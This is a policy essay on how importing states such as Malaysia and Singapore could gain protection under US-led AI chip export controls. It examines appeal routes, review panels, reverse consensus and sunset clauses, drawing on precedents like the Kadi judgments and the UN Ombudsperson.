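Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a chip club that importing states have joined. Seven governments signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India signed in February 2026. The EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Singapore and the Philippines were the only South East Asian signatories in mid-2026, and Taiwan took part without signing, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026.

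Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* gives a state no vote, since the declaration sets up no decision-making body. It is not a treaty, and on supply the signatories promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner, and finds few tangible results so far. He also warns that the coalition will lose its purpose if partners see no clear benefits.

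On 15 November 2026, ten of the signatories, including Singapore, India, Qatar and the UAE, adopted a further declaration in San Francisco (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with supply-chain cooperation and could become a place where importers comment on chip rules before they take effect. The declaration does not oblige Singapore to enforce American controls. Its preamble only reaffirms the importance of cooperation in enforcing the signatories' "respective policies".

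India joined Pax Silica mainly for supply reasons. S. Krishnan, the official who signed for India, said the important thing was "access to the technology and being part of that value chain" (Ahmad 2026, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains*). He wanted India to hold a large enough place in the chain that others could not ignore it. India's influence would then come from production, as the Netherlands' does through ASML, and would not depend on a seat in a supplier group.

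The Gulf states have done better through direct bargaining. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an AI company in the UAE, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. The UAE gained approval to receive chips without licences in July 2026. These deals give the Gulf states chips but no vote, and Washington can end them alone. Even so, they have so far protected the UAE better than signing Pax Silica as a founder protected Singapore.

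### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

Two proposals from 2024 would give states access to chips in return for accepting common rules on AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered peaceful nuclear technology alongside controls on its military use. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits of AI, and use export controls to stop non-members from undermining either effort. Most states willing to follow the rules could join. A member that broke them would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and AI software.

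O'Keefe wants importing states that are likely to receive shared benefits to take the lead in describing what they need and to help shape the whole package from the start. He also expects the members' informal cooperation on export controls to need procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". He does not say whether those procedures would include a vote, and others could decide to cut off chips to a member without one.

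He also points out that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep its chips. Sharing has to help the recipient without giving it the means to break the rules, and nobody has yet shown how to do this with physical chips. Rented computing power is easier to cut off, but renting makes the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international AI agency would set safety standards for developing the most advanced AI, and suppliers would promise not to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified as compliant. A country that lost its certification could regain it by correcting the fault. Belfield argues that countries could not escape the threat of losing these exports by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years.

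Certification under this scheme gives an importing state a supply of chips but no vote. The state might have a say in the agency that writes the standards, but Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. He acknowledges that critics could see the same unfair division as in the NPT, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, large buyers without strict AI laws, might resent the conditions. The scheme also fits Malaysia poorly, because certification would depend on how a country regulates the development of advanced AI, whereas the November rule concerns the resale and rental of chips. Malaysia could fail certification despite having an excellent customs service, or pass a model AI law while smugglers still used its ports. The chip registry and audits that Belfield proposes as earlier steps suit Malaysia better.

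Simpler offers to share the benefits of AI do not promise recipients a say in decisions. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) group these offers into sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing profits. They warn that powerful states could use such offers to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests, so they recommend that poorer countries take part in wider decisions about AI as well as in talks about what they will receive.

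### The country-listing case: Malaysia and Singapore

Membership in existing supplier groups gives a state little protection against being listed. Brazil belongs to both the nuclear and the missile groups, and BIS put it on the November list. Under the abandoned 2025 rule, only 18 of Wassenaar's 42 members, counting the United States, were in the top tier. Another 23, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced caps on chips. BIS had given India easier access to other sensitive goods in 2018 because of its memberships, but did not extend that treatment to AI chips.

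Singapore is the clearest case. It helped to found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration four days before the American licence requirement for exports to Singapore took effect. Ang's (2026) *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* reports that the government replied that Singapore was a trusted hub and did not condone companies using their links with it to evade other countries' laws. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly channelled Nvidia chips to China, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. The company says its business was lawful. The coalition gave Singapore no right to hear Washington's concerns before the rule took effect or to answer them, though Washington may have had good grounds for them.

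Singapore would be safer in a chip group whose members promised one another a hearing before any listing. Joining would be a small burden, since its control list already follows those of the suppliers and it depends on its reputation with investors. It would also receive the group's refusal notices, so in the diversion case its customs officers could check whether the refused buyer was using another name.

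Malaysia has more to gain from such a promise but would have to give up more for it. Its data-centre boom depends partly on Chinese tenants such as ByteDance, which a group led by the United States would expect it to restrict. The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026), a column in a Malaysian newspaper, describes a country determined to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing. Its prime minister has instead raised the problem with American chipmakers, according to The Star's *Malaysia engaging with US chipmakers amid tariff, export concerns, says PM Anwar* (2026). In July 2025 Malaysia also began to require permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. This was a step towards adherence, but it did not keep Malaysia off the list.

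Adherence would suit Malaysia better than membership if the suppliers gave something definite in return. They could copy the consultation clause in India's waiver and add a right to reasons and time to reply before a change affecting Malaysia takes effect, which India lacked in 2011. Malaysia would have no vote over the controls on China, which would reassure Washington, and no formal seat in an American-led group, which would be easier to defend at home. Full membership would also come too slowly to stop a listing that officials were already drafting. India waited nearly eight years between its nuclear waiver and its first admission to a supplier group, and a single neighbour that competes with Malaysia for data centres could block its application to a group that decides by consensus.

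## Independent review of licence refusals and blacklistings

A state that follows the suppliers' rules without a vote needs protection when a supplier turns against it. A hearing before the decision helps, but the supplier still judges the answer to its own accusation. Review by somebody else would change that, and its value depends on four choices:

- Who may bring a case: a company, its government or both.
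- What the reviewer may examine: whether officials followed the procedure, whether their facts were right, or whether their judgement was sound.
- What evidence the reviewer sees, including secret intelligence.
- What the reviewer can order: reasons, a fresh decision or a reversal.

A review can be strong on one of these and weak on another. For example, a court with the power to reverse any decision is of little use to a refused buyer if officials can withhold their evidence from the judges.

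### Appeals inside the Commerce Department

*Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations lets anyone directly harmed by a BIS decision appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the agency. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, normally held in Washington, but the Under Secretary can refuse. The Under Secretary has no fixed deadline but must rule within "a reasonable time", in writing and with reasons. That ruling is final. The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

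The Under Secretary can review the whole case, including the secret file and whether the decision was wise, and can reverse the decision. However, the review has limited independence because the Under Secretary also heads the agency that made the decision and may delegate the appeal to a subordinate there.

The appeals procedure does not cover regulations such as the November list, so Malaysia cannot appeal against being on it, even though the export rules' definition of a "person" includes governments. It can only ask BIS to change the rule, as anyone may at any time. A company that BIS refuses a licence under the rule can appeal, but whether Malaysia should have been on the list is irrelevant to that appeal.

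Refusals are common for some destinations. BIS told Congress in 2023 that it had refused, or returned without a decision, about 26 per cent of the roughly 5,000 applications for exports to China that it reviewed the year before. Applicants whose applications are returned have no refusal to contest.

### Getting off the Entity List

Companies on the Entity List have a separate, weaker remedy, which is the right to ask for removal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) wrote this right into its rules in August 2008, in the same amendment that widened the reasons for listing companies.

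A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides these requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one. If five agencies vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, a proposal to add a company passes half the time and a request for removal passes one time in 32. Even if each agency is 80 per cent likely to favour removal, all five agree only about a third of the time.

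The committee must vote on a company's request within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. Its reply must state the decision, but the procedure does not require it to give reasons. An agency that disagrees with the decision can take it to two higher committees and then to the president, and the higher committees can remove a company from the Entity List without a unanimous vote. The company cannot take the decision any further, because the appeals procedure excludes Entity List decisions.

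The same tilt shows in the rules for validated end-users, foreign buyers whom the US government trusts to receive certain goods without individual licences. The committee must agree unanimously to admit a buyer but can remove one by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. A bias towards caution is defensible, since a company that comes off the blacklist by mistake can buy a great deal before anyone notices. But correcting a mistaken decision requires officials to admit their own error.

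BIS usually removes companies from its blacklist because they have changed their conduct. It listed the Canadian company Sandvine in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its network equipment to monitor and censor the internet, and removed it eight months later, after it promised to leave dozens of countries. Access to officials can also help, and a Thai cloud company could hardly count on as quick a response as Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, received. BIS listed Arrow's Chinese subsidiaries in October 2025 and told the company within about ten days that it would remove them.

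### What American courts can do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on court review of government agencies. A judge therefore cannot strike down a listing merely because it was arbitrary or had too little evidence behind it. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the act. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers, but in July 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because it thought the company was unlikely to win. A similar argument has better prospects against the November rule on data centres, since WilmerHale doubts that BIS has any power over rented compute.

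Courts review blacklistings more closely where the exemption does not apply. The Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, for example, is subject to ordinary judicial review. In March 2021 a judge suspended the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi after finding the evidence thin (part of it was a state award to the company's founder), and the department dropped the listing two months later. In September 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, though he rejected some of the department's grounds. In both cases the judges checked whether the evidence fitted the definition in the statute, rather than replacing the government's view of security with their own, as critics of review fear.

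### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of Al-Qaida's supporters, which obliged every UN member to freeze his assets. He saw no evidence and had no hearing. The EU carried out the freeze through its own regulation, so he sued the EU. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair the procedure.

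The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons and listed him again. He sued again, and in July 2013 the court made a final ruling in his favour. It held that the authorities must substantiate at least one of their reasons for a listing. Judges may examine secret material that the listed person cannot see, but if the authorities withhold it from the judges too, the judges must decide on the remaining material. The authorities had substantiated none of the allegations against Kadi. He had waited nearly twelve years, and the UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012.

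The court had no power over the Security Council, but its power over the officials in Europe who enforced the Council's decisions was enough to worry governments that could not obey both the court and the Council. Importing states are in a loosely similar position. A Malaysian court cannot overturn an American licence refusal, but it could in principle require Malaysian officials to produce evidence before refusing one of the country's own permits for exporting American AI chips.

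### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded in December 2009 by creating the Office of the Ombudsperson through Resolution 1904. The Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the list of people and organisations linked to Al-Qaida and, now, Islamic State. Listed people apply directly and do not need a lawyer or their government's support, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*.

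Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was the Ombudsperson until October 2025. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) explains that the Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the applicant, usually in person, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. The test is whether there is still a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, so a removal does not mean that the original listing was wrong.

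#### How reverse consensus works

The Council strengthened the office in 2011 with a form of reverse consensus. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on the applicant end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they don't all agree, any member can ask for the matter to go to the Security Council, which then has another 60 days to decide.

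Suppose each of the 15 members independently has a one-in-ten chance of favouring removal. Under ordinary consensus, all 15 would have to favour it, which would practically never happen. Under reverse consensus, the applicant stays on the list only if all 15 want to keep it there. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power of 15, or 21 per cent, so the applicant comes off the list 79 per cent of the time. The real effect is smaller because allies vote alike, but the applicant's opponents, rather than its supporters, now have to get everyone to agree.

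The route to the Security Council weakens the rule, because the permanent members have vetoes there. No member used that route during the five years that the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, held the post, and the committee never overrode her.

#### The record so far

By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 requests that went through the whole process, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025). It granted 72, which removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list, and refused 33. The 69 per cent success rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole list, because people with good cases are more likely to apply. Recent applicants have done worse, with two removals in the last five decisions.

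Those five cases took between twelve and a half and fourteen months each. The committee decided the three refusals on the day Malanjum presented his report. The two removals came 60 and 63 days after the presentation, about as long as the rule gives members to object.

Malanjum's reports openly describe the office's weaknesses. It depends on governments for evidence, and in two cases that closed in 2024, seven governments did not reply. By 2025 it had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, which is useful but far from universal coverage. Lack of money forced Malanjum to cancel an interview trip in one case, though it later went ahead, and he worked as a consultant on contracts that depended on the budget. He also thought the office lacked real autonomy within the UN Secretariat. However, since June 2024 applicants have received the Ombudsperson's full report whether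 they win or lose, with deletions only for security reasons.

A chip reviewer would need a budget that the supplier states could not cut mid-case. It would also have to work much faster, since a data-centre company may not survive fourteen months without processors.

### The security exception in trade law

The Ombudsperson hears people and organisations. Governments can challenge one another's trade restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid most limits on exports. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade exempts action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself whether this exception applies.

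A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was obstructing Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed as a matter of fact. Russia could define its own security interests and choose its measures, provided that it acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

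In December 2022, WTO panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and to an American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label. They ruled against the United States because they found no emergency serious enough. To defend the five-country list, Washington might prefer the part of the exception that covers trade directly or indirectly supplying a military establishment. Diverted chips could fall under that part, but Washington would need some evidence of who receives them. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but Kumar notes in Völkerrechtsblog that no panel has yet applied the trade rules to AI chips.

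The remedy is the weak part, because the loser can block a panel's report by appealing. WTO members adopt these reports by reverse consensus, meaning that a report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. They have never rejected one. But an appealed report must wait for the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The United States appealed against the 2022 rulings the following month, and they have had no legal effect.

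Brazil and Singapore have joined a substitute appeals arrangement, but the United States has not. Even a binding ruling would give a small importer little leverage, because the usual penalty for ignoring one is that the winner may raise trade barriers against the loser. If Malaysia taxed American goods, it would mostly hurt its own buyers.

### Refusal notices that the buyer never sees

When a member of a supplier group refuses an export licence and notifies the other members, nobody tells the buyer. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime consult one another after a refusal, so one official's mistake can close several markets to the buyer. If the United States wrongly refuses a licence for sales to a Malaysian company, Dutch and Japanese sellers may also turn the company down without it learning why.

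Keeping the reasons for a refusal secret has a purpose, because a smuggler who reads them learns which front company to abandon. But the buyer already knows that it did not get the goods, and it has no way to have the information about it corrected. EU governments must review within three years each refusal they have notified to one another, which is better than letting it stand indefinitely, but the buyer has no part in that review either. A chip regime could go further and require a government that loses a review to withdraw its notice from everyone who received it.

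### A review panel for chip decisions

This design borrows from each of these bodies. Three reviewers, drawn from a standing list that suppliers and importers had agreed on, would hear each case. None would come from the supplier concerned or the complaining state, and all would have clearance to read secret evidence.

| | A state that a supplier has listed | A company that a supplier has refused or blacklisted |
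|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The state | The company, with or without its government's support |
| What the panel examines | Whether the facts meet the agreed criteria for listing | Whether specific evidence links the company to diversion |
| What the panel sees | Everything the supplier relied on | Everything the supplier relied on |
| What the panel can order | Binding findings of fact and a new decision | Binding findings of fact, a new decision and withdrawal of refusal notices |

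Companies should be able to seek review of a licence refusal without their government's support, because a government may trade away one company's grievance for a better general deal. But a company cannot sensibly defend a country's customs service, so states should bring the challenges to blacklistings.

Making the panel's findings of fact binding would be a compromise between letting it only advise and letting it overturn decisions. If the panel found that a supplier's evidence about Thailand was wrong, the supplier would have to remove Thailand from the list or give a different reason for keeping it there. The United States would still choose its own policy, just as the WTO panel left Russia to choose its own measures. Under a reverse-consensus rule, the findings would take effect unless every member of the regime rejected them, and there would be no appeal to a body that one member can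 disable.

#### Proving a risk of diversion

In the country-listing case, the five states would challenge a claim about the future, namely that chips sent to them are likely to go astray. Nobody can prove a forecast as one proves a theft. A supplier could reasonably restrict exports whenever

p × H > C,

where p is the probability of serious diversion, H is the harm it would do and C is the cost of the restriction. If the harm is ten times the cost, a probability of just over 10 per cent is enough, so a panel that demanded proof of a likelihood above one half would be asking too much. But the supplier bears most of H and the importer most of C, and three reviewers have no better claim than either to settle the ratio. The members should fix a threshold in advance when they agree on the criteria. The panel would then ask only whether the past events behind the forecast had probably happened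 and whether they reached the threshold.

Even a numerical criterion can be hard to apply. Suppose the criterion is that more than 2 per cent of the chips delivered in the past year have gone missing, and inspectors check 400 chips at random and cannot find 10. They would estimate that 2.5 per cent are missing, but because of sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a measured rate of 2.5 per cent meant the true rate was above 2, they would have to check some 2,600 chips, and more if thefts cluster in a few buildings. The rules therefore have to say who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It might be fair for the supplier to lose if the host had let inspectors in, and for the host to lose otherwise.

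The five countries would probably fare differently. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and the panel would have to treat the case both as a sign of diversion and as proof of enforcement. The supplier would need separate evidence for Brazil.

#### Deadlines and what happens during the review

By default, the reviews described so far leave the restriction in force while the case runs, although the Under Secretary or a judge can sometimes suspend it. That default is right for a suspected smuggler but harsh on a country, because investors may leave before it wins its case. Suspending the restriction, however, would encourage stockpiling. The model treaty clause offers a compromise by letting deliveries continue at up to their recent monthly average.

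With sixty days' notice of the listing and ninety days for the panel to rule, the ceiling would last about five months. If a country imports 3,000 H100-class chips a month and 2.5 per cent are diverted, about 375 would be diverted in that time, which is about half of the November rule's data-centre threshold of roughly 760 H100s. A supplier would still object that smugglers would divert a larger share if they knew the deadline was coming. To address this, the supplier could still cut off individual buyers on specific evidence, as the treaty clause allows, and only the country's listing would be delayed.

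If the panel missed its ninety days, the ceiling would simply continue, which would give neither side much reason to drag out the case.

The diversion case needs the opposite order, with the cut-off first and the review afterwards. The supplier would stop shipments to the operator at once. Within a week or so the operator would receive as much of the accusation as was safe to disclose, and the panel would rule within thirty days. The operator's honest customers should also be able to give evidence, because they lose computing power through no fault of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a similar loss of access to AI models in June 2026, when a US order required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models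 off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

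## Sunset clauses and periodic review

A review panel can correct a mistaken listing only if the listed state brings a case and wins it. An expiry or review date in the restriction shifts the work to the supplier, which must renew the restriction by then or at least reconsider it. How much this helps an importing state depends on what happens if nobody acts.

### Expiry, review and renegotiation

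People often use "sunset clause" for three different devices. A sunset clause in the strict sense ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires officials to examine the measure by a set date, but the measure stays in force until somebody changes it. A renegotiation clause requires the parties to open talks on new terms, as Intelsat's founders had to, and the old terms normally apply until the parties agree.

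The effect of the first two also depends on who decides:

| Who decides | Control that expires unless renewed | Control that stands unless changed |
|---|---|---|
| One government | It keeps the control by signing a renewal | It keeps the control by doing nothing |
| A majority of members | Half the members can end it | Half the members can keep it |
| All members, by consensus | Any one member can end it | Any one member can keep it |

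In the imagined body of 40 states, if each member independently objects to a proposal 2 per cent of the time, at least one member blocks it 55 per cent of the time. A control therefore has a 55 per cent chance of ending if the proposal is to renew it, and the same chance of surviving if the proposal is to repeal it, even though each member is 98 per cent likely to want it repealed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has used a sunset clause to control a fast-changing technology. In December 1998 its members placed export controls on mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. The controls would expire after two years unless every member agreed to renew them. The members dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000.

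### An American law that kept expiring

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the legal basis for US controls on dual-use goods, had an end date, so Congress had to keep renewing it. Congress let it lapse for more than a year in 1984–85, again from 1990 to 1993 and from 1994 to 2000, and for good in August 2001. Each time, the president kept the existing regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

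Foreign buyers would hardly have noticed the lapses, which mattered more inside the United States because the emergency law carried lower fines and gave the Commerce Department's investigators no police powers of their own. The emergency also had an end date, but the president could renew it every year without Congress. In 2018 Congress passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, with no end date. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, still cited the 2001 emergency order among its legal bases.

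### EU sanctions on Russia

Most EU sanctions on Russia expire unless all 27 member states renew them. The economic sanctions date from July 2014, and the member states have renewed them more than twenty times, usually for six months. In June 2026 they agreed to a twelve-month renewal, the first in years, which runs to 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

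Asset freezes and travel bans on named people and companies have stayed on the shorter, six-month cycle. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the March renewal kept more than 2,700 names on the list, after some governments had tried to remove a few. For the September renewal, most governments wanted a full year, but Slovakia alone insisted on six months and asked for several names to be removed, according to *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026). The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reports that on 14 September, a day before the listings were due to end, the envoys could agree on only seven more days. By then two countries were holding out for one oligarch's removal from the list, according to ntv's *EU verlängert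 Russland-Sanktionen nicht wie geplant* (2026).

If each of the 27 EU governments had independently refused 2 per cent of the time, the economic sanctions would have had about one chance in 55,000 of surviving twenty renewals. They survived because governments threatened vetoes to win concessions and then voted yes. In March 2025, for example, Hungary's resistance got several people removed from the sanctions list, including the fertiliser magnate Viatcheslav Kantor.

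To avoid the problem, the other EU governments froze Russia's central-bank reserves indefinitely in December 2025. They used a treaty article that requires only a qualified majority, so that Hungary could no longer threaten every six months to release the money.

### Resolution 2231 and the return of sanctions

UN Security Council Resolution 2231 combined an end date with a veto-proof way to restore sanctions. The Council adopted it in July 2015 to endorse an agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The remaining UN restrictions were to end for good on 18 October 2025. Until then, any state still taking part in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

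Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. The draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and received four on 19 September, so no permanent member had to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Russia and China called this unlawful and refused to recognise the sanctions, so the mechanism restored the legal obligation but did not secure compliance from two of Iran's main trading partners.

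The end date also affected when the sanctions returned. The three European governments had offered to postpone their return if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. But the governments would have lost the power to restore the sanctions after 18 October, so they had little reason to wait.

The same mechanism could make chip suppliers more willing to let a listing lapse. If chips went missing in Malaysia after its listing ended, a supplier's notice would restore the listing after 30 days unless the members voted to keep Malaysia off. Because a single supplier could start this process, importing states would need some protection, such as a requirement for new evidence.

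### Dates in American chip rules

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule had no expiry date. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and the Federal Register notice provided for its automatic return afterwards.

The United States had agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On 23 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary announced that the two countries had extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Exporters still did not know whether the suspension would also continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS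 published the extension on 9 November, a day before the rule would have returned, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before issuing either the suspension or the extension.

A second date concerned chip designers. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, unless, for example, BIS has approved its designer. Designers that applied for approval by 13 April 2026 could count as "authorized" for 180 days. Six days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications, according to BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The November rule has since made this status more important for designers in the five listed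 countries, because it removed other ways for factories to clear those designers' chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The AI Diffusion Rule had starting dates but no end date. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. The law firm Pillsbury writes that companies then had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. A twelve-month sunset clause would have ended the rule in January 2026, ten months before BIS removed it. The delay also hurt the suppliers, because data centres renting chips to Chinese companies multiplied in countries such as Singapore while no rule was in force, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five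 Nations*.

BIS's October 2023 expansion of the chip controls also raised expectations of regular review. Press sources expected updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, but importing states cannot enforce that expectation.

### Why thresholds age

A fixed limit covers more ordinary activity as chips improve, as with the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP for data centres. Reaching it takes about 760 H100s, which date from 2022, but only about 200 of the newer GB300s, or fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. If performance per chip doubles every two years, about 100 chips will be enough in 2028 and 50 in 2030. By then, a Thai data centre could need a licence because one rack was running a customer-service chatbot for the local branch of a Chinese carmaker.

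Thresholds for single chips become outdated in the same way. The limit BIS set in October 2023 covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

Supporters of expiring thresholds argue that each one should lapse after a year or two unless officials can justify it again. This argument is strongest if the purpose is to keep China a fixed distance behind the leading chips, because the threshold then has to rise as those chips improve. It is weaker if the purpose is to deny a particular capability, such as training a model that could help to design weapons. The computing power needed for that does not rise when chips improve, and it falls as programmers find more efficient methods. Expiry would then remove the control just as it was becoming easier to get around.

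Thresholds sometimes need tightening too. Officials lowered them in 2023 partly because Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the 2022 limits, according to Head Topics. A scheduled review lets officials tighten or loosen a threshold, whereas automatic expiry only loosens it.

### Objections to end dates

Companies and importing states need to know what the rules will be. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and its lenders will not wait for an annual vote. An adviser to AI companies in Singapore told CNA that if a developer "can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits". The Affiliates Rule illustrates the problem, since exporters learned what would happen to it only a day in advance. But rules without end dates have been no more stable, as the AI Diffusion Rule showed, and BIS introduced the five-country licence requirement with only a few days' notice. Most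 of the uncertainty comes from late decisions, so requiring the renewal vote to take place well before the end date would remove much of it.

Buyers and governments may also wait for a control to expire. A trader could store chips in an unlisted country and ship them to Malaysia on the day its listing lapsed. A government might postpone a costly customs reform, hoping it would soon be unnecessary. Some companies seem to have waited in this way when the Affiliates Rule was suspended, since Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) warned those that had paused preparations to catch up quickly. Waiting is less attractive if renewal depends on what the host country has done during the year.

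The most serious objection is that governments can bargain over each renewal. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the rule's end date as a possible negotiating tool, and National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) says the rule's return may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance. Washington could make Malaysia's renewal depend on tariffs or investment, and Malaysia could offer concessions unrelated to smuggling. A listing with no end date allows the same bargaining, but an annual vote guarantees an occasion for it. Negotiators can limit this by tying the vote to published evidence and by requiring the consent of more states than a supplier can easily win over with side deals.

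### A twelve-month listing

The National Law Review's summary of the November rule describes a mechanism for adding countries but mentions no end date for the five already listed. A clause with an end date might read:

> A party's listing ends after twelve months. The other parties may renew it for twelve months at a time if a majority of voting supplier parties and at least a third of voting importing parties approve. They shall vote on each listed party separately, at least thirty days before its listing ends. Sixty days before the vote, the supplier that proposed the listing shall publish, for the latest twelve months, how many chips the listed party received, how many of them inspectors checked and how many inspectors could not find. If renewal fails, no supplier may restore the listing, or impose its equivalent under another law, without evidence that arose after the vote.

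The ban on an equivalent restriction deals with what happened to the Export Administration Act.

With 8 suppliers and 32 importers, 31 importers could vote on Malaysia's listing, and at least 11 would have to agree if all voted. If the other four listed states voted no, the supplier would need 11 of the remaining 27 votes, or 41 per cent. A full double majority would require 16 of the 27, or 59 per cent. The lower threshold gives suppliers a realistic chance of renewing a justified listing, while winning 11 votes by offering easier licences is much harder than winning one. Because the clause counts only votes cast, an importer that feared both sides could abstain without blocking the renewal.

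If the clause had applied to the list of 19 November 2026, the figures would have been due by 21 August 2027 and the vote by 20 October. The figures would have covered about three months before the listing, which would help members see whether anything had changed.

At least some of the figures are obtainable. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said his government tracks how chips are deployed in its data centres and can facilitate American checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also pointed out that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, so the clause counts chips received instead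 of sales.

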